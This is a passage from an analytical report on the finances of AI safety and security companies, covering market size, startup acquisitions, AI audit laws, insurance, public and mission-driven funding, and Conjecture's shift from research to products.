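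Vanta, a larger seller of compliance software, helps companies prove that they meet security standards. Its ARR passed $300 million in April 2026, three times its level two years earlier, and its valuation of $4.15 billion is about 14 times its ARR. Fortune credits much of the recent growth to unsupervised AI use, but Vanta already had a business that didn't depend on AI. Businesses may be more willing to pay for AI checks that come with a certificate their own customers already demand.

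### How much will businesses spend?

In *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), the research firm Gartner expects spending on AI governance platforms to reach $492 million in 2026 and pass $1 billion by 2030. That is growth of about 19% a year, healthy but far below the tripling that startups advertise. A company with a tenth of the 2026 market would have $49 million in revenue and be worth about $490 million at ten times revenue. The market could therefore support a few good businesses, but probably not many that satisfy venture investors.

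Gartner's forecast also depends mainly on regulation. If governments delayed or weakened their AI rules, some of this spending would disappear even during an AI investment boom. In a contraction, existing legal duties would help protect that spending.

Sellers like to quote surveys, which mostly measure plans and worries rather than spending. CTech's report on Noma cites research by the bank UBS in which 53% of organisations planned to adopt AI agents by 2026. In HiddenLayer's own survey, nearly a third of organisations were unsure whether they had suffered an AI-related breach. Mark Hatfield, whose firm invested in HiddenLayer, argued that businesses "don't shift budgets at this pace unless a problem is urgent". But he has an obvious interest in the company, and tenfold growth from a small base may not have shifted much money.

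Sales are better evidence. Palo Alto's AI security product, Prisma AIRS, passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue by the end of July 2026, with over 800 customers, or about $125,000 each. If HiddenLayer's 50 new customers paid the same, they would bring in $6.25 million a year, though some are large organisations that may pay much more.

The Palo Alto figure has a weakness too, because many customers buy several of its products in one contract and Palo Alto decides how much of the price to assign to each. One payments company signed a $53 million deal that included between $5 million and $10 million for Prisma AIRS. The ARR is real, but some of those customers might not have bought Prisma AIRS on its own.

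### Competing with free

A startup that sells only a filter is in a difficult position because Meta gives away Llama Guard, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and the big cloud companies offer filters alongside the AI models they rent out. In December 2024 Amazon cut its price for content filters to 15 cents per 1,000 blocks of up to 1,000 characters each. At that price, checking the million messages in the earlier example and a one-block reply to each would cost $300 a month. The average Prisma AIRS customer pays about 35 times as much, for a much broader product.

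Free tools can also win users without producing much revenue. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo by March 2026, and that teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies relied on it. Its basic version is free, so those numbers are little evidence of whether it could have supported itself.

Independent security companies have two advantages over AI developers. First, most businesses use AI from several suppliers, and an independent company can cover them all. Zenity covers agents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none of those developers has much reason to build good controls for its rivals' products. Second, independent companies can report faults that developers seldom advertise in their own products. Zenity's researchers have published weaknesses in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and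 in the AI company Perplexity's web browser.

Larger security companies threaten the startups more than free tools do because, like the startups, they can cover models from many suppliers. PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) argues that the cost of managing dozens of separate tools will push businesses towards a few broad platforms. It also reports that the 14 listed vendors it follows had only 18% of the industry's revenue in 2023, so the shift was far from complete. A contraction could speed it up, because businesses can easily save money by dropping a small vendor when a large one offers something similar in an existing contract.

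### What the buyers paid

Eight large security companies spent more than $2 billion on AI security startups in the 18 months to autumn 2025, according to Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*. The table also includes later deals and two with no published price. Prices come from press reports or estimates unless the buyer confirmed them, and the sums raised are rounded totals of announced funding rounds.

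| Startup | Buyer | Announced | Price | Raised before | Price as a multiple of money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | About $500 million | $44 million | 11 |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | $650 million | $108 million | 6 |
| Apex Security | Tenable | May 2025 | About $105 million | $7 million | 15 |
| Invariant Labs | Snyk | June 2025 | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
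| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | August 2025 | About $250 million | $23 million | 11 |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | September 2025 | $300 million to $350 million | $28 million | 12 |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million | About $40 million | 5 |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $260 million | $52 million | 5 |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | About $300 million | $30 million | 10 |
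| Koi | Palo Alto Networks | February 2026 | $400 million | $48 million | 8 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | Not published | $23 million | Unknown |
| LayerX | Akamai | May 2026 | $205 million | About $45 million | 5 |
| Astrix | Cisco | First half of 2026 | $400 million | $85 million | 5 |

CTech reported the prices for Koi and Astrix, and SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) the price for LayerX.

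Every published price was high enough for the founders and staff to do well. If investors own 40% of a company, an ordinary liquidation preference no longer affects how the proceeds are split once the price passes 2.5 times the money raised, and all eleven prices are above that. CalypsoAI's price was among the lowest relative to the money raised, but founders and staff with 60% would still have shared $108 million. Some of that may have been pay that they receive only if they stay.

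Small teams that had raised little sold for the most per employee. The data security company Cyera paid about $50 million, or about $10 million per employee, for Genie Security, which was months old and had five employees, according to Security Buzz (2026).

Promptfoo is the hardest to judge. The data firm PitchBook valued it at $119 million after its last round, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026), while the research firm Sacra gives $85.5 million. If OpenAI paid only half the lower figure, about $43 million, investors would have been entitled to their $23 million first, and the founders and staff would have received at least $19 million.

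The table probably makes selling look better than it is, because companies are more willing to disclose high prices than low ones. Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026), a legal guide, found that buyers in Israel, home of many of these startups, were increasingly hiring a company's staff or buying only some of its assets, at lower prices. In August 2026 Cribl, a data company, bought just the technology behind one of Radiant Security's AI products, according to The CyberWire. Around the same time Fortinet, which had bought Lacework cheaply in 2024, bought the AI security startup Virtue AI; The CyberWire's list gives no price. Kroll's *Cybersecurity Sector Update* (2026) found that the number of security acquisitions was close to the previous year's record while their total value stayed low.

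The independent companies have raised too much to benefit from a sale at these prices. If investors own 40% of each, the liquidation preference stops reducing everyone else's share at $330 million for Noma, about $390 million for HiddenLayer and about $460 million for Zenity. Only Protect AI and Robust Intelligence sold for more than Zenity's threshold. If Zenity sold for $300 million, as Lakera did, its investors would take $185 million first and leave $115 million, or 38%, for everyone else. Lakera's founders and staff would have received $180 million if they owned 60%.

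A large round therefore gives a company more time to increase its sales but makes being bought at a modest price much less attractive. Within about two months of Noma's Series B, two of its Israeli competitors, Aim and Prompt Security, had instead each agreed to be bought for around $300 million.

### Two products under new owners

Protect AI's work has continued inside Prisma AIRS, a bigger product that Palo Alto Networks announced in April 2025, on the same day as its purchase of the company. Protect AI's main services, scanning models and attacking them to find faults, are now parts of Prisma AIRS, which Palo Alto Networks also sells as protection for AI systems in use. Prisma AIRS had just over 100 customers in early 2026, according to Eberly in *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2*, and more than 800 by the end of July.

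The purchase looks like a gain for the safety of ordinary businesses, since many more of them now use Protect AI's tools. Much of the credit probably belongs to Palo Alto's sales staff, who already had relationships with thousands of large companies. An independent Protect AI would have had to win those customers one at a time.

It is less clear what happens to work that earns no money. Protect AI gave away a model scanner, ModelScan, and a filter, LLM Guard. Their open licences let anyone keep using and changing the code, whatever Palo Alto decides, but only a paid team is likely to update them every month against new attacks. Palo Alto has an incentive to put its best people on the version it sells.

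When OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, it promised to keep developing the free tool while adding Promptfoo's technology to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run AI agents. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, also promised to keep serving existing customers. Both companies had an interest in reassuring users at the time. A better test of these promises is whether the free version still gets new features after a few years, or only Frontier does.

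Promptfoo's second problem is that developers use it to compare models from competing companies, and one of those companies, OpenAI, now owns it. OpenAI could favour its own models without changing any tests, for instance by adding support for them first. Anyone can read the code, so crude favouritism would be easy to spot, but gradual neglect of rivals' models would be harder to prove.

Buyers sometimes want the research as much as the product. CTech reported that Check Point planned to make Lakera's Zurich office its worldwide centre for AI security research, and Otto wrote in CyberScoop that the team would be the foundation of a new centre of excellence. The plan may give Lakera's researchers more money than they had before, but Check Point will choose what they study, as ServiceNow did for Element AI's researchers.

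### Would the buyers keep paying in a contraction?

The largest buyers could easily afford to buy these startups. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Palo Alto had revenue of $3.44 billion and turned 56.2% of it into free cash flow by its own adjusted measure, according to secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026). That is about $1.9 billion, so Palo Alto would generate enough cash to cover Protect AI's price in roughly a month.

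Big purchases often use shares instead of cash. On 18 November Palo Alto agreed to buy Applied Compute, which helps businesses adapt and run open AI models, for $4.5 billion in shares. That is more than all the published prices in the table combined. At $337.16 a share, Palo Alto must issue about 13.3 million new shares, or 1.6% of the existing 821 million. At half that share price, it would have had to issue new shares equal to 3.3% of the existing total, and its shareholders might have objected. Buying a $300 million startup with shares would cause trivial dilution at either price.

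Security shares fell along with AI shares in the autumn, but good sales brought investors back to Palo Alto Networks. Its shares rose 10% on 18 November, before it published its results, and another 9% that evening, according to MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock gets a fresh AI-fueled boost from earnings* (2026). They had gained 86% over the year but were still 20.7% below their October peak. Palo Alto sells to data-centre builders and AI labs, though most of its revenue comes from elsewhere.

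Shareholders are less patient when purchases reduce profits. Earlier deals had pushed Palo Alto to a net loss in the quarter to July, and its shares slipped when it published the results, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks beats estimates but margin concerns send shares lower*. It was back in profit by the next quarter. In a long slump, companies would face growing pressure to protect profits and could easily postpone small speculative purchases.

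Smaller buyers would stop acquiring startups sooner. SentinelOne, which bought Prompt Security for about $250 million, had revenue of $315 million in its latest quarter and a net loss of $41 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SentinelOne Q3 2027* (2026). It has also borrowed through convertible notes and plans to spend up to $300 million buying back its shares. If its share price fell further, buybacks might look like a better use of money than another acquisition.

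The number of possible buyers is also shrinking. On 23 November CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). Both companies had been buying startups. A startup that could have sought competing offers from them will have one bidder instead of two, and that bidder may spend a year or more combining two large businesses.

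Whether large vendors buy AI security startups may depend more on their motives than on money. Forrester thought that they bought these startups mainly to avoid being the only one without such a product. Most of them now have one, so few still need to buy a new company that sells filters. Demand has moved to tools that control agents, which explains the interest in Koi and Astrix. If a contraction slowed the arrival of new kinds of AI, the gaps that security companies feel they must fill would also appear more slowly.

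The startups in the table that sold in 2025 and 2026 would each have received more than twice what their investors put in, even at half the published price. Zenity would sell for $325 million at half of Protect AI's price, which is the highest in the table. Its investors would take $185 million of that, leaving less than half for the founders and staff, even if they owned 60% of the company.

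## Who would still pay if ordinary investors withdrew?

Legally required outside audits could be the steadiest other source of money, because developers can't cancel them to save cash. But Illinois is the only American state that requires them, its audits start in 2028, and they will probably be worth only tens of millions of dollars a year. Insurers could create many more buyers but have sold little AI coverage so far. Governments and safety-focused investors could keep small companies in business. Chip makers and AI developers have far more money than any of these, but they would probably cut back at the same time as ordinary investors.

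### Which laws force a purchase?

Most AI laws require a developer to publish something, which its own lawyers and researchers can write. Few require it to hire anyone.

| Rule | Who it covers | Must they hire an outsider? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers that offer them in the EU | No | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
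| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Usually, but not necessarily for a fee | August 2025 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Sellers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices | For some systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | No | January 2027 |
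| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Yes, every year | January 2028 for audits |
| US federal testing framework | Developers of models with advanced hacking abilities | No | Finalised in August 2026 |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework and reviews its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. The later start for audits gives developers time to prepare, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires anything similar, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

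Demand for these audits should hold up well in a contraction, because a developer that releases fewer models buys fewer pre-release tests but still needs one audit a year. The market is small, though. If eight developers each paid $2 million a year, the total would be $16 million.

Testing companies would also have to share that money with accounting firms. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants know well, and an auditor can meet the requirement for AI expertise by contracting with people who have it. Apollo Research might therefore work as an accounting firm's subcontractor and receive only part of the fee.

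The fines are low for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a developer might find a fine cheaper than an audit. But the other consequences of openly breaking a safety law would probably be worse than the fine.

Congress could also change the rules before 2028. The Trump administration wants one federal law instead of many state laws, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes. Such a law could cancel the Illinois audits or extend them nationwide. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A testing company with 18 months of cash can't safely plan on either outcome.

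### Laws that only require documents

New York's original RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but the final version does not, and neither does California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under SB 53, a developer's report on a new model must disclose the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any", in the words of Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so a developer can lawfully report that it used none.

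New York's amended law has the same revenue threshold as California's. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline may lead them to buy monitoring software, but their own engineers can also build it.

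Critics doubt that documents are enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, California could enforce the law only against fairly egregious violations. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules but thinks California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that Illinois may represent the next phase of regulation, in which developers must prove that their safety processes work. If so, demand for outside testing would grow over several years, too slowly to help a company that runs short of money in 2027.

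California took a smaller step in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for approving independent organisations that assess AI systems, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors can carry out audits the law covers. It also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

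Neither law requires developers to buy an audit. Approval may help an assessor win customers, but registration will add costs that a company with 400 employees can absorb more easily than one with 20. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it thought they would add to the patchwork of state rules.

The federal framework leaves even less work for private testers. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government tests models for hacking abilities and asks developers for up to 30 days of early access to the most capable ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The federation recommends adding outside assessors, but it suggests research centres that work mainly for the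 government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, partly because they don't depend on AI developers for money. That criterion would count against most of the venture-backed testers.

People disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", while the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. This matters little to testing companies, because government staff would do the testing either way. A developer might still pay Irregular to run a similar test first, to avoid a surprise in the official result.

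That rehearsal would be hard to design. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to test them and reduce serious risks, but lets them do the testing themselves. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes further. It is voluntary guidance on how to comply with the Act, as Georgetown University's research centre CSET explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

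Developers that sign agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models as well as their own staff. The European Commission lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or if the developer searches early and can't find qualified evaluators. A public call open for 20 business days is an acceptable search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

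If several testing companies closed in a contraction, developers would find it easier to claim the second exception by showing that nobody suitable was available. That would shrink the demand meant to support the remaining testers.

The code also requires developers to give evaluators enough time, and 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. Irregular usually completes its pre-release tests in two or three days, so careful compliance would mean more paid work. If four specialists spent 20 days on each of the four risks that the code singles out (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), at $2,000 a day each, testing one model would cost $640,000. If six developers each released four models a year that needed the full process, the total would be about $15 million a year.

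Adding $16 million for the Illinois audits brings the total to $31 million a year. At ten times revenue, this entire legally supported market would justify about $310 million in company value, less than Irregular's reported 2025 valuation of $450 million.

Even the $15 million may not all reach companies. The code requires developers to provide access, information and other resources but not to pay a fee, so a nonprofit such as METR could do the work for free. The definition of independence may also exclude some paid testers, because an evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A tester that earns most of its revenue from OpenAI arguably isn't independent when it evaluates OpenAI's models. If regulators read the definition strictly, a company with many small customers would qualify more easily than one with three large ones.

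The recent delays to the AI Act affect a different group of companies. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules for AI built into regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA. The duties on general-purpose models were already in force, and the amendments expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

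Sellers of governance software, such as Credo AI, lose most from the delay, because some customers will now buy later. A seller that had 20 months of cash in August 2026 and expected a rush of orders that month would have only four months left when the stand-alone rules start. Many of those customers can assess their own systems, so they may buy record-keeping software but not an outside inspection. Where the law requires an inspection, established product certifiers have an advantage over startups.

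### Insurance

Insurance could create buyers without any new law. Many businesses have liability policies that don't mention AI, so insurers might have to pay for harm that a chatbot or agent causes. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some business policies.

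A business whose policy has such an exclusion has to bear the risk itself or buy separate cover, and an insurer selling that cover needs to know how likely the AI is to cause a loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that raised $15 million in 2025, combines risk assessment with insurance. It has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, and an agent that passes an audit and technical tests receives a certificate that helps its maker get insurance.

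Suppose a business's AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, and an insurer charges $150,000 to cover the expected loss, its costs and its profit. If testing and repairs halve the chance of a loss, the premium falls to $75,000. The business saves $75,000 a year, so paying $50,000 a year for the work makes sense. If 400 businesses did the same, they would spend $20 million a year, more than the estimate for the Illinois audits.

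Cyber insurance offers some support for this idea. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, insurers raised prices and began requiring customers to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Many businesses bought it partly to keep their cover. The demand came from losses, so it would have existed even in a bad year for venture capital.

The evidence of sales so far is mostly announcements about single customers. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced insurance for its voice agents in early 2026, based on an AIUC-1 certificate. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than expected. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, but this has not led to a large testing industry.

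Insurers have a good reason to move slowly. They can pay for one company's large loss, but thousands of businesses use the same few models, and a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. If insurers exclude AI and offer no affordable cover for it, businesses will worry more but will have no AI premium that paying for tests could lower.

If AI investment contracted, Munich Re and the Lloyd's insurers could keep selling AI cover because they earn their money insuring ships, buildings and many other risks. AIUC is a startup and would need more venture money or enough sales to replace it. It could run short of money before many customers had learned to ask for its certificate.

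### Government money

Governments have more stable budgets than AI investors, but they spend most of their AI safety money on their own staff or on academic research. Britain's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year. Its grant programmes are open to companies as well as universities, but the grants are small. One £5 million fund offered up to £200,000 (about $265,000) per project, which would cover about two weeks of losses at a testing company that loses $500,000 a month.

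The institute's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, had grown to £27 million by early 2026 and offered up to £1 million per project. Some of that money came from OpenAI, so even this public programme depends partly on the AI industry. Britain's research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems, work similar to what Sequent and &Truth do.

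The institute's American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does its testing in-house. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. The European Commission has hired outsiders through a tender worth about €9 million over three years. The tender had six parts, so an average winner would receive about €500,000 a year, enough to pay for a few researchers.

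Defence agencies have larger budgets, but they mostly buy AI rather than tests of it. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the dispute over Anthropic's contract shows how quickly politics can interrupt that income. Security companies have won smaller sums. In August 2025 the defence research agency DARPA awarded $3 million to Trail of Bits and $1.5 million to Theori in a contest to build AI that finds and repairs software flaws. HiddenLayer lists defence and intelligence agencies among its new customers but does not publish the contracts' value.

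Government contracts also take a long time to win. An agency may need a year to get from a first meeting to a signed contract, and the company's staff may need security clearances before they can start. A company that turns to governments only after investors have refused it will probably run out of money before it wins a contract. A company that already has a small contract is better placed, because agencies usually find it easier to extend a contract than to start one.

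### Investors who want AI to be safe

Some venture funds choose companies partly for their effect on safety. Halcyon Ventures works alongside a grantmaking nonprofit, Halcyon Futures, so the group can support a project as either a charity or a business. Juniper Ventures specialises in startups that make AI safer and took part in Goodfire's $7 million seed round in 2024. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, started by Geoff Ralston, the former head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, announced standard investments of $100,000. Jaan Tallinn's firm, Metaplanet, can invest much more, as it did in Anthropic's $124 million first round.

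Mission-driven funds are well suited to a company's first round. They can join large rounds, but someone else usually has to supply most of the money. A $50 million fund that backs 20 companies has $2.5 million for each, including any follow-up money. An ordinary Series B of $25 million would take half of such a fund, and Goodfire's $150 million Series B was three times its size.

Small early investors can back useful businesses in markets too small for large funds. For example, a fund that puts $500,000 into a company valued at $10 million owns 5%. If later rounds reduce that to 4% and the company sells for $100 million, the fund receives $4 million, or eight times its investment. An ordinary fund that invested $10 million for a tenth of the same company would only get its money back.

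Mission-driven investors mostly use the usual terms. Ralston's fund uses a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity", in which the investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells some. The fund's $10 million valuation cap means its $100,000 buys about 1% of the company, or more if the next valuation is lower. The company never has to repay the money, so a SAFE can't push it into bankruptcy as a loan might. Mission-driven investors may also accept a public benefit corporation or independent directors more readily than others, but most still want a profit, partly so that they can invest it again.

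Mission-driven funds can keep small teams going through a contraction, but Irregular or Goodfire would need a much richer backer. A $500,000 investment would give Sequent five more months if it were losing $100,000 a month, but it would last a company losing $2 million a month about a week.

Anthropic's listing may have created some funders who would still pay. The company recorded a $2 billion non-cash expense for matching employees' donations, so charities presumably receive shares. If Anthropic valued the shares at the $83 offer price, they would have been worth about $1.8 billion at November's low and $2.9 billion in early December. Employees choose the causes and may give most of the money to other causes, but even a tenth would pay for a great deal of safety research.

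That money depends on one AI company's share price. A charity that sells its shares early can plan several years of grants, but one that keeps them will have less to give if the price falls. American charities are also allowed to fund companies only for charitable purposes. They could pay for Apollo's governance research or buy shares in a company whose work serves their mission, but they couldn't simply cover a software company's losses.

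### Chip makers and AI developers

Strategic investors have the money to replace ordinary venture funds. Nvidia's $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence was a hundred times the size of the imagined mission-driven fund. But a chip maker's profits tend to fall faster than its sales. Suppose it sells $200 billion of chips a year, pays $50 billion to make them and has $50 billion of other costs that it can't quickly cut, leaving a profit of $100 billion. If sales and production costs both fall by 40%, its profit falls by 60%, to $40 billion. If it always invests the same share of profit in startups, those investments also fall by 60%.

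Corporate investment in American startups reached about $15 billion in 2000, then fell by more than four-fifths over the next two years as the internet bubble collapsed. Many companies closed their venture divisions because shareholders had little patience for losses outside the main business.

AI developers, which are often customers of these companies as well as investors in them, would be under similar pressure. If Anthropic had to find money for its computing contracts, it would be unlikely to give Goodfire new funding. It might support a supplier it badly needed, but it could also hire the supplier's best researchers for much less money.

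The argument is weaker for strategic investors outside AI. HiddenLayer's earlier backers included the venture arms of Capital One, a bank, and Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence contractor. Both companies earn most of their money from customers who would still need their services in an AI slump, and both have reasons to want secure AI. But they could cut their venture budgets in a general recession.

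A safety company that takes money from an AI developer can also lose future business. Under the Illinois law, neither an auditor nor a developer may have a financial interest in the other, so Goodfire could not audit Anthropic while Anthropic owned Goodfire shares. A testing company that accepted a developer's investment to get through 2027 might be barred from conducting that developer's compulsory audits in 2028.

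## What happens to safety research when a company runs short of money?

A safety company that runs short of money can often survive by dropping research that no customer pays for. Conjecture, a London company, raised about $10 million in 2022 to work on aligning AI with what people intend. Within a year it replaced its research programme and turned towards products, and in March 2026 its chief executive announced that it was winding down. In a contraction, more companies would be under pressure to drop such research. Researchers and computing power would get cheaper, which could help safety work, but AI developers might also cut their own safety teams.

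### Research without a buyer goes first

A hypothetical safety company has $12 million in the bank and three teams. Its testers cost $300,000 a month and bring in $350,000 of gross profit. The product team also costs $300,000 and brings in $200,000. The long-term researchers cost $400,000 and bring in nothing.

| What the company does | Monthly loss | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all three teams | $450,000 | 27 months |
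| Closes the product team | $350,000 | 34 months |
| Halves the research team | $250,000 | 48 months |
| Closes the research team | $50,000 | 20 years |

A manager who doubts that investors will fund another round has a clear reason to close the research team. Testers who joined because of the research may then leave, and the company may lose work that could have become a product, but these losses would come after the next payroll is due. Goodfire's Silico, for example, began as a tool for the company's own scientists.

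The researchers who stay probably spend more of their time on products. They also publish less, because no customer pays for the weeks it takes to write up a result, and a result the company might sell is worth more if competitors can't read it. Staff whose share options have lost their value start considering offers from larger labs. Those with the best offers tend to leave first, so the next investor sees a weaker team.

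### Conjecture's plan

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022, according to the company's *Our Story*. Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a community that built free language models. Conjecture's investors included Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, and Daniel Gross, who later co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX was about to become Anthropic's largest backer, also invested. So did the venture firm Plural, whose partner Ian Hogarth led the investment. Unusually for a venture firm, Plural said it invested because alignment remained unsolved and would take major scientific breakthroughs.

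In its founding announcement, Conjecture (2022) argued that a for-profit company with products could raise money quickly while keeping "as much freedom as possible to expand alignment research". Appealing to more investors would make it easier to choose ones who supported its mission, and would give its researchers more security to work on an idea for years. The founders kept complete control. This argument depends on having a choice of investors, so it is weakest in a contraction.

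None of the planned research had an obvious buyer. The company planned to develop new ways of thinking about language models and interpretability methods that would work on very large models, and to write a history of ideas about alignment. It would keep results private unless an internal review cleared them, because it feared that some could help people build dangerous systems. When a company publishes little, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is doing so for safety or to save money.

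Conjecture grew from four people to at least 22 by mid-2023. If each person cost $250,000 a year, including computing, $10 million would fund a team of 22 for about 22 months, or a team of eight for five years.

### A failed round and a new direction

In August 2022 Conjecture discussed its plans with the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, and about 15 people who helped choose its grants. FTX collapsed that November. In a long assessment of Conjecture published in 2023, two anonymous critics wrote that the company had tried to raise a larger round from investors who cared mainly about safety, but that the round largely failed and Conjecture turned to ordinary venture investors.

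At about that time the company also changed its research to a new programme, cognitive emulation, which aimed to build AI systems with known limits that reason roughly as people do, so that people could follow and predict them. In early 2023 it released Verbalize, software that turns speech into text. The critics estimated that a third of the staff worked on products and thought Verbalize was no more powerful than free alternatives.

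The timing of Conjecture's change of course fits a shortage of money, but the company also had a scientific reason for it. It had already said publicly that its early research was weak.

Two people who had written Conjecture's most admired essay, on language models as simulators of many characters, left in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change of programme, among them Lee Sharkey, the lead author of a post on sparse autoencoders, which later became the dominant method for interpreting neural networks. *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (Beren, 2026), a former Conjecture researcher's review of his own career, credits his work there with helping to start the boom in that method. He has a stake in the claim, and Nick Cammarata's recent paper has cast doubt on the method's value. Still, other groups built on the idea for years after Conjecture had dropped it.

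Sharkey went on to co-found Apollo Research and later joined Goodfire, so his research continued after Conjecture changed its programme, largely because donors and investors were willing to fund it elsewhere. Conjecture's investors had paid for the early work and got nothing from what followed. In a contraction, fewer organisations would hire the people that a company like Conjecture lost.

Conjecture later described itself in more commercial terms. In 2022 it had promised to study powerful models "without pushing the capabilities frontier". It later said it was building its own state-of-the-art language models, with cognitive emulation on top, and argued that businesses wanted AI that behaved predictably. The company may still have kept its promise, since a state-of-the-art model isn't necessarily the strongest in the world. The critics had warned in 2023 that the pressure would grow. If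 a product built on Conjecture's models sold well, a competitor could copy it using a stronger model, and Conjecture would then have to train stronger models too or buy them from the labs whose work it feared.

### The critics and the replies

The critics mainly complained that Conjecture's research was poor, that the company had hired too many people before finding a promising direction, and that it had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety. They advised safety researchers to work almost anywhere else in the field. They also accused the company of describing itself differently to different audiences, but they cited only unnamed sources for this, so readers couldn't check it.

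Conjecture called the assessment a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. Its leaders objected that the critics had used outdated information and confidential discussions from the previous August, and had turned a disagreement about strategy into an attack on the company's reputation. They saw the real danger in OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which they said were building superintelligence by choice, not because investors demanded it. The critics denied relying on the confidential discussions, and said that more than 90% of their assessment came from public information and their own judgement.

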